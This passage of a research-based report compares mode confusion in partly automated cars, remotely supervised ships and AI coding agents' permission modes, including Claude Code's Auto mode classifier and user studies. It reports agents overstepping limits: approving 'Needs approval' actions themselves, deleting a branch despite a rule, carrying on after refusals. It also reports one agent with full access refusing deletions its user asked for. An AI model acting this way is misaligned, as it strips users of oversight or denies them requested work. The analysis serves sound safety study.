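Investigators could reconstruct this much only because Ford recorded the data voluntarily and helped to decode it. US rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system is on. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car recorded no crash data, and Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum.

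### Rules on monitoring and mode displays

Since 2024, the European Union has required new models to have a system that warns distracted drivers, and since July 2026 the rule has covered all new vehicles. The system must work in both manual and partly automated driving. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers, sets stricter conditions for its top safety ratings. The table compares these requirements with the system in the two Fords.

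| | Ford, 2022 model | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds in 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Euro NCAP's rule would have caught this unless he had at some point watched the road for two seconds without a break. But he had already received two alerts in that time, the second eight seconds before the crash, so another might not have changed what he did.

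The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended one that would require monitoring systems to count repeated short glances and detect phones in the driver's line of sight. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides whether to adopt the standard.

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while most manufacturers reported fewer than 32. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data that its cars transmitted, and other manufacturers may never hear about many of theirs, so these counts do not show that Teslas crash more often. NHTSA also investigates individual cases. Emirates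 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 of Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance.

Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation No. 157 to Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It requires the car to show the driver when the system is active and when to take over. A UN forum approved further rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026).

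Displaying the mode is not enough, since the car in Gothenburg did so and drivers still misunderstood it. The Dutch government is considering whether to assess how drivers and automation interact before approving a car for sale. Van der Ploeg and colleagues designed a method for this, in which the approval authority examines the finished car and its manual for ways mode confusion could arise. The method could expose a gap like Ford's 65 mph limit, if the manufacturer disclosed the limit to the authority.

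### Ships supervised from shore

Operators of remotely supervised ships work in a control centre on land and usually have more time than a driver. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes two modes. In remote control, the operator steers the ship in real time. In remote supervision, the ship navigates by itself and the operator intervenes only when necessary.

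The change from supervision to control can start in two ways. A "backup" operator watches the incoming information and decides when to take over, while a "passive-control" operator stays on standby until the system signals that it needs help. Passive control leaves the operator freer for other work, but it depends on the system detecting when it needs help. If the sensors miss a fishing boat, the system sends no signal and the ship stays in supervision mode.

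The review describes three possible outcomes when the system does detect a hazard. The system may propose a manoeuvre and carry it out with the operator's approval. The operator may reject the proposal and steer manually. The system may also have no proposal, in which case the operator has to both devise a manoeuvre and carry it out. This last case gives the operator the most work and the least help, because even a rejected proposal shows how the system interpreted the situation.

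The international specification ISO/TS 23860 divides the work more finely. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) lists strategic control, in which the operator instructs a whole fleet; tactical control of a single ship over a shorter period; direct control of a ship's functions; and monitoring. An operator could be monitoring several ships when one of them suddenly needs direct control.

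The operator then has to catch up on that ship's situation, which is the out-of-the-loop problem again. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a survey by Wróbel and others about conventional merchant ships, which suggests that responding and regaining situation awareness can take minutes, including the walk to the controls. The time available before a hazard becomes critical is also several minutes but varies widely.

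That variation matters more than the averages. Suppose that an operator needs 4 minutes on average to recover, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that hazards allow 5 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the spare time averages 1 minute with a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 minutes

The operator would be too late in about 34 percent of cases, when the spare time fell below zero. If the ship raised the alarm 3 minutes earlier, the share would drop to about 5 percent. To do so at 12 knots, the ship would have to detect the hazard about 1.1 kilometres sooner.

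The evidence so far supports giving each operator one ship, although companies could save on crews by having one person supervise several. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a controlled study in which performance worsened when operators supervised three vessels. It found no published demonstration that one person can supervise several with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Under a schedule its Maritime Safety Committee agreed in 2025, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026. A mandatory code is due by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. The code uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a particular autonomous or remote function is meant to work. Designers can use a departure from these conditions as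 a third trigger for changing the mode, besides the operator's judgement and the system's request for help. For example, if fog becomes too thick for autonomous navigation, the ship can alert the operator before it meets another vessel.

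## Permission modes in AI software agents

An AI coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request in ordinary language. Designers can list the conditions in which an autonomous ship may navigate by itself, but such a list is harder to write for a coding agent because one request can lead it to correct a spelling mistake and, a minute later, to delete a folder. Vendors therefore let users choose an operating mode, called a permission mode, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* defines by what the agent can do in a session without asking first.

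The table lists the modes of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. It follows *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which describes the version current on 12 November 2026.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reads files | The user, one action at a time |
| Accept Edits | Also edits files and runs a few basic file commands in the working folder | The user, one action at a time |
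| Plan | Reads, explores and writes a plan | The user, who normally approves the plan before any edits |
| Auto | Whatever passes an automatic check | A second AI model, the classifier |
| Don't Ask | Reads files and uses tools the user approved in advance | Nobody; the software refuses |
| Bypass Permissions | Almost everything | Nobody; the agent goes ahead |

Manual mode is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent acts once the user approves. Auto mode has no obvious place on the scale, because the scale covers one person and one computer, and in Auto a second computer approves the actions. Don't Ask is also hard to place, because it leaves the user out entirely, yet the agent can do less than in Manual, where the user might approve the action.

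*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes similar modes in an agent that a Brazilian software company built for its own developers. In approval mode, the developer confirms every edit and command, but the agent reads files without asking because confirming each read would have meant too many prompts. In autonomous mode, the agent works with little interruption. The company later added a planning mode because the agent started work as soon as it received a request, and developers with complex tasks wanted to check its strategy first.

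### Which mode a session is in

Two people can open Claude Code on the same day and start in different modes. Soldani explains that from version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in Auto. Shortly before that, only sessions on certain subscription plans did. On some cloud services, users of versions 2.1.158 to 2.1.206 had to change a setting before they could use Auto, according to Anthropic's documentation. Sessions that would normally start in Auto start in Manual if Auto is unavailable.

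Those built-in defaults apply only when nothing else sets the mode. In a terminal, an option typed at launch takes priority, followed by the settings files. VS Code follows a different order and may reuse the mode the user most recently picked, except for Plan and Bypass Permissions, which apply to only one conversation.

The mode can also change during a session while the user is thinking about something else. A user who approves a plan picks the next mode from the same menu, much as a pilot's input for one purpose can indirectly change the mode. The option to continue with few prompts selects Auto in most sessions, Accept Edits where Auto is unavailable, and Bypass Permissions if the user started the session with that mode enabled. When an agent in Accept Edits, Auto or Bypass Permissions starts helper agents, they run in its mode even if their own configuration specifies another.

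The keyboard shortcut for changing modes, Shift+Tab, can cause the kind of error Norman described. Each press moves to the next mode in a cycle, but the cycle varies between sessions. In a basic session, Manual follows Plan. In others, Auto or Bypass Permissions follows it, depending on the user's subscription plan and launch options. Someone who learned the shortcut on one computer could therefore turn off every permission prompt on another while trying to turn them on.

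Soldani rightly advises users to check the mode indicator instead of assuming which mode is active. However, the mode alone does not determine what the agent will ask about, because users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active users of the terminal version had written such rules by June 2026, and that most of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, and they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. A cautious user who switches from Auto to Manual therefore removes a check on the commands those rules cover.

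Labels can mislead in other products as well. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested whether five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI kept to the permissions they set. They ran the tests in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, each permission could be "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Users who selected "Needs approval" had good reason to expect to be asked, but the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating a draft email, without notifying them. The only way Michael and Roesner found to stop this was to remove the chatbot's access to the tool. They could test the products only from the outside, and the behaviour may have changed since.

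Manuals go out of date quickly. Soldani lists 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that were wrong, incomplete or reversed by November. His own first edition, published in August, said one kind of helper agent had a fixed mode, a claim the documentation no longer supports. He checked most statements against Anthropic's documentation rather than the running software, so even the corrected version describes how the product is supposed to work.

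### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people use these modes. It draws on records of Claude Code sessions from a time when the agent asked for approval by default. New users ran about 20 percent of their sessions with every action approved automatically, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response.

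According to Anthropic, as people gain experience they stop checking each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. Pinto and colleagues saw the same progression at Zup, where developers moved from approval mode to autonomous mode at their own pace. In Sheridan and Hennessy's terms, these users approve less and monitor and intervene more.

The figures do not show that experienced users supervise more closely. An agent that never stops to ask can do more in one turn, so there is more in each turn to interrupt. If a new user's agent takes 5 actions per turn and an experienced user's takes 15, a new user who interrupts 5 percent of turns interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9 percent does so only 0.6 times. Anthropic also points out that users had to switch away from the default to get automatic approval, so part of the shift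 may come from people setting up the product the way they had always wanted it. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This makes it closer to mixed-initiative control than it would appear from its permission modes alone, although the agent is asking the user to answer a question, not to choose a mode.

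### What developers say about their approvals

Usage records show that a user approved an action but not whether the user read the request. Researchers asked users about this in two studies from the autumn of 2026. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

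About three quarters of them looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they did not expect. This selectiveness is reasonable if people can recognise risky requests at a glance, but someone clicking through familiar prompts may not notice an unfamiliar one. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all.

Refusals could also be ambiguous. One interviewee, working in a mode that asked for permission, refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on with the task. Agents are designed to look for another approach after a refusal, which is often what the user wants, but this interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. A common work space like the one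 Pacaux-Lemoine and Debernard designed could record that distinction, since it includes strategies as well as actions.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid research platform, and kept about a third of the 583 responses after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and some from bots. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave an agent in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in these ratings, and differences between kinds of work explained 2.1 percent. The rest could be error or individual developers' preferences for particular kinds of work. Like the process operators who stayed with one favourite level of automation, developers seem to choose a mode partly out of personal habit.

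The main finding is that developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review cannot make up for approving actions without close review, because an agent can expose a password or delete a database while writing code with nothing wrong in it.

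Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who were not aware of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more problems and approved more requests. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining requests less closely, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate.

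Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents developers in general. People probably overstate how carefully they read, so they may read even less carefully than the surveys suggest.

Writing rules in advance helps drone operators avoid decisions at busy moments, but it may not solve the problem for people supervising software agents. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote themselves stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the approval to an AI model. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide when the action came up.

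### A new default

Anthropic introduced Auto mode in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 7 August it announced that new sessions on most subscription plans would start in Auto from the following week, unless the user had set another default. Auto uses a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasons for them, so a persuasive explanation from the agent cannot affect its decisions. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto is therefore partly adaptive automation, since repeated blocks trigger the return to user approval.

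Anthropic takes users' 97 percent approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show that, because if 98 of every 100 prompts concern harmless actions, an attentive user approves 98 and a user who never reads them approves all 100. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent presents, so they do object in other cases. However, an attentive user would find more to change in a plan, which is longer than a command and often a first draft.

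A controlled test is much better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
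|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

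The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files would probably do better. A sixfold improvement seems implausible, though, and the decline over a session matches what Salerno's interviewees said about themselves. The test also doesn't count how often people rejected safe commands, so someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

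An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives both error rates. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The machine's model of the operator failed in the same way when Chiou and colleagues' switcher came into conflict with people reading hazard signs.

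Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would block 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four out of five blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable if a false alarm only makes the agent try another approach, but a user who sees mostly false alarms could learn to approve blocked actions without checking them.

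Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3 percent of Manual sessions and 2.4 percent of Auto sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because people chose their own mode and may have used Manual for riskier work. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, although outside firms ran some of the testing.

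The evidence favors Auto over Manual as most people seem to use it. It does not show that Auto is better than a person who reads every request, and the engineering post calls switching to Auto "arguably a regression" for such a user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic selected the mode here, not the operator or the agent. A person who had worked in Manual for months without choosing it would see a notice on the screen and then begin the next session in Auto. Many will probably stay in Auto if they resemble the drone operators whose preferred interval between prompts depended on the interval they started with.

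### Thirty incidents

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) looked for accounts of lost control on the public pages where users report problems with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A script ranked 1,161 reports by how likely they were to describe a loss of control. Yan judged 106 of them and reconstructed 30 incidents in detail, comparing what the user had relied on with what the software enforced.

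| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 |
| The user did not know the agent could do something | 5 |
| The user understood an enforced control correctly, and it failed | 3 |

In one of the three outright failures, a developer had forbidden an agent to delete branches, which are parallel versions of a project. The agent deleted a branch twice, even though the tool listed the rule as active and the developer had good mode awareness by any ordinary test.

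The 17 cases are closer to the trouble pilots have. One user kept safety rules in a project folder, as the documentation allowed, but the rules applied to only some of the ways the agent could edit a file. A damaged file spread into the backups before the user noticed. Another user turned on a display setting meant for screen sharing, which also disabled the project's permissions for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem. Hidden settings could also make an agent too cautious. One agent with "full access" refused to delete files its user had explicitly told it to delete.

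In 16 of the 30 incidents, the user noticed only after damage had occurred. Nine users noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and no report described anyone noticing before the action began. This is partly because Yan included only incidents that involved a crossed boundary or a failed attempt to regain control, which would rarely include cases where the user saw the danger and prevented it.

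The incidents show that an agent can do harm while its controls work as built, as in the Asiana case. The sample cannot support an estimate of any rate, because Yan chose well-documented incidents, people seldom file reports about agents that cause no trouble, and one researcher did all the coding without a consistency check. The counts therefore do not show that hidden controls cause more than half of all failures, or that one product is safer than another.

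### Where the older concepts fit

The concept of mode error applies unchanged to AI software agents. A user who waits for a prompt before a deletion when the session is in Auto makes the same error of omission as a pilot who waits for an autothrottle in HOLD to add power. The out-of-the-loop problem also applies, but with agents, people can lose track of what the agent is doing even while approving every action.

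This challenges the idea that consent keeps a person in control. The Patriot crews' veto was weak because they had little time to use it. A coding agent in Manual mode waits as long as the user likes, yet the testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. Extra time helps people only if they still see that they have a decision to make.

Mode awareness applies less well to coding agents than to autothrottles. An autothrottle in HOLD never moves the thrust levers, so a pilot who knows the mode and its rule knows what the autothrottle will do. In a coding agent, code enforces permission rules, but the model might not follow a written instruction, and nothing makes the agent keep to a habit the user has observed. Yan argues that users need to know which mode is active, what each control covers, and which part of the agent enforces it.

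Degani and Heymann's method could find the traps in the starting modes and the keyboard shortcut, because those follow fixed rules. It cannot find them in the classifier, which evaluates each action based on what the user has said. The classifier may allow a command in one session and block it in another, and no manual could list every case.

After a coding agent fails, the conversation, the files and any outside services can each be at a different point, which complicates undoing the mistake. This problem hardly exists in a cockpit, because an aircraft has one altitude even if the crew and the computer disagree about it. Claude Code can rewind a session, but Soldani warns that this does not recall a message already sent or restore a file changed only by a command. One Codex user restarted after a shutdown and found the recent conversation gone and an old checkpoint on the screen with a Continue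 button. The user did not press it because doing so might have repeated work that had already taken effect.
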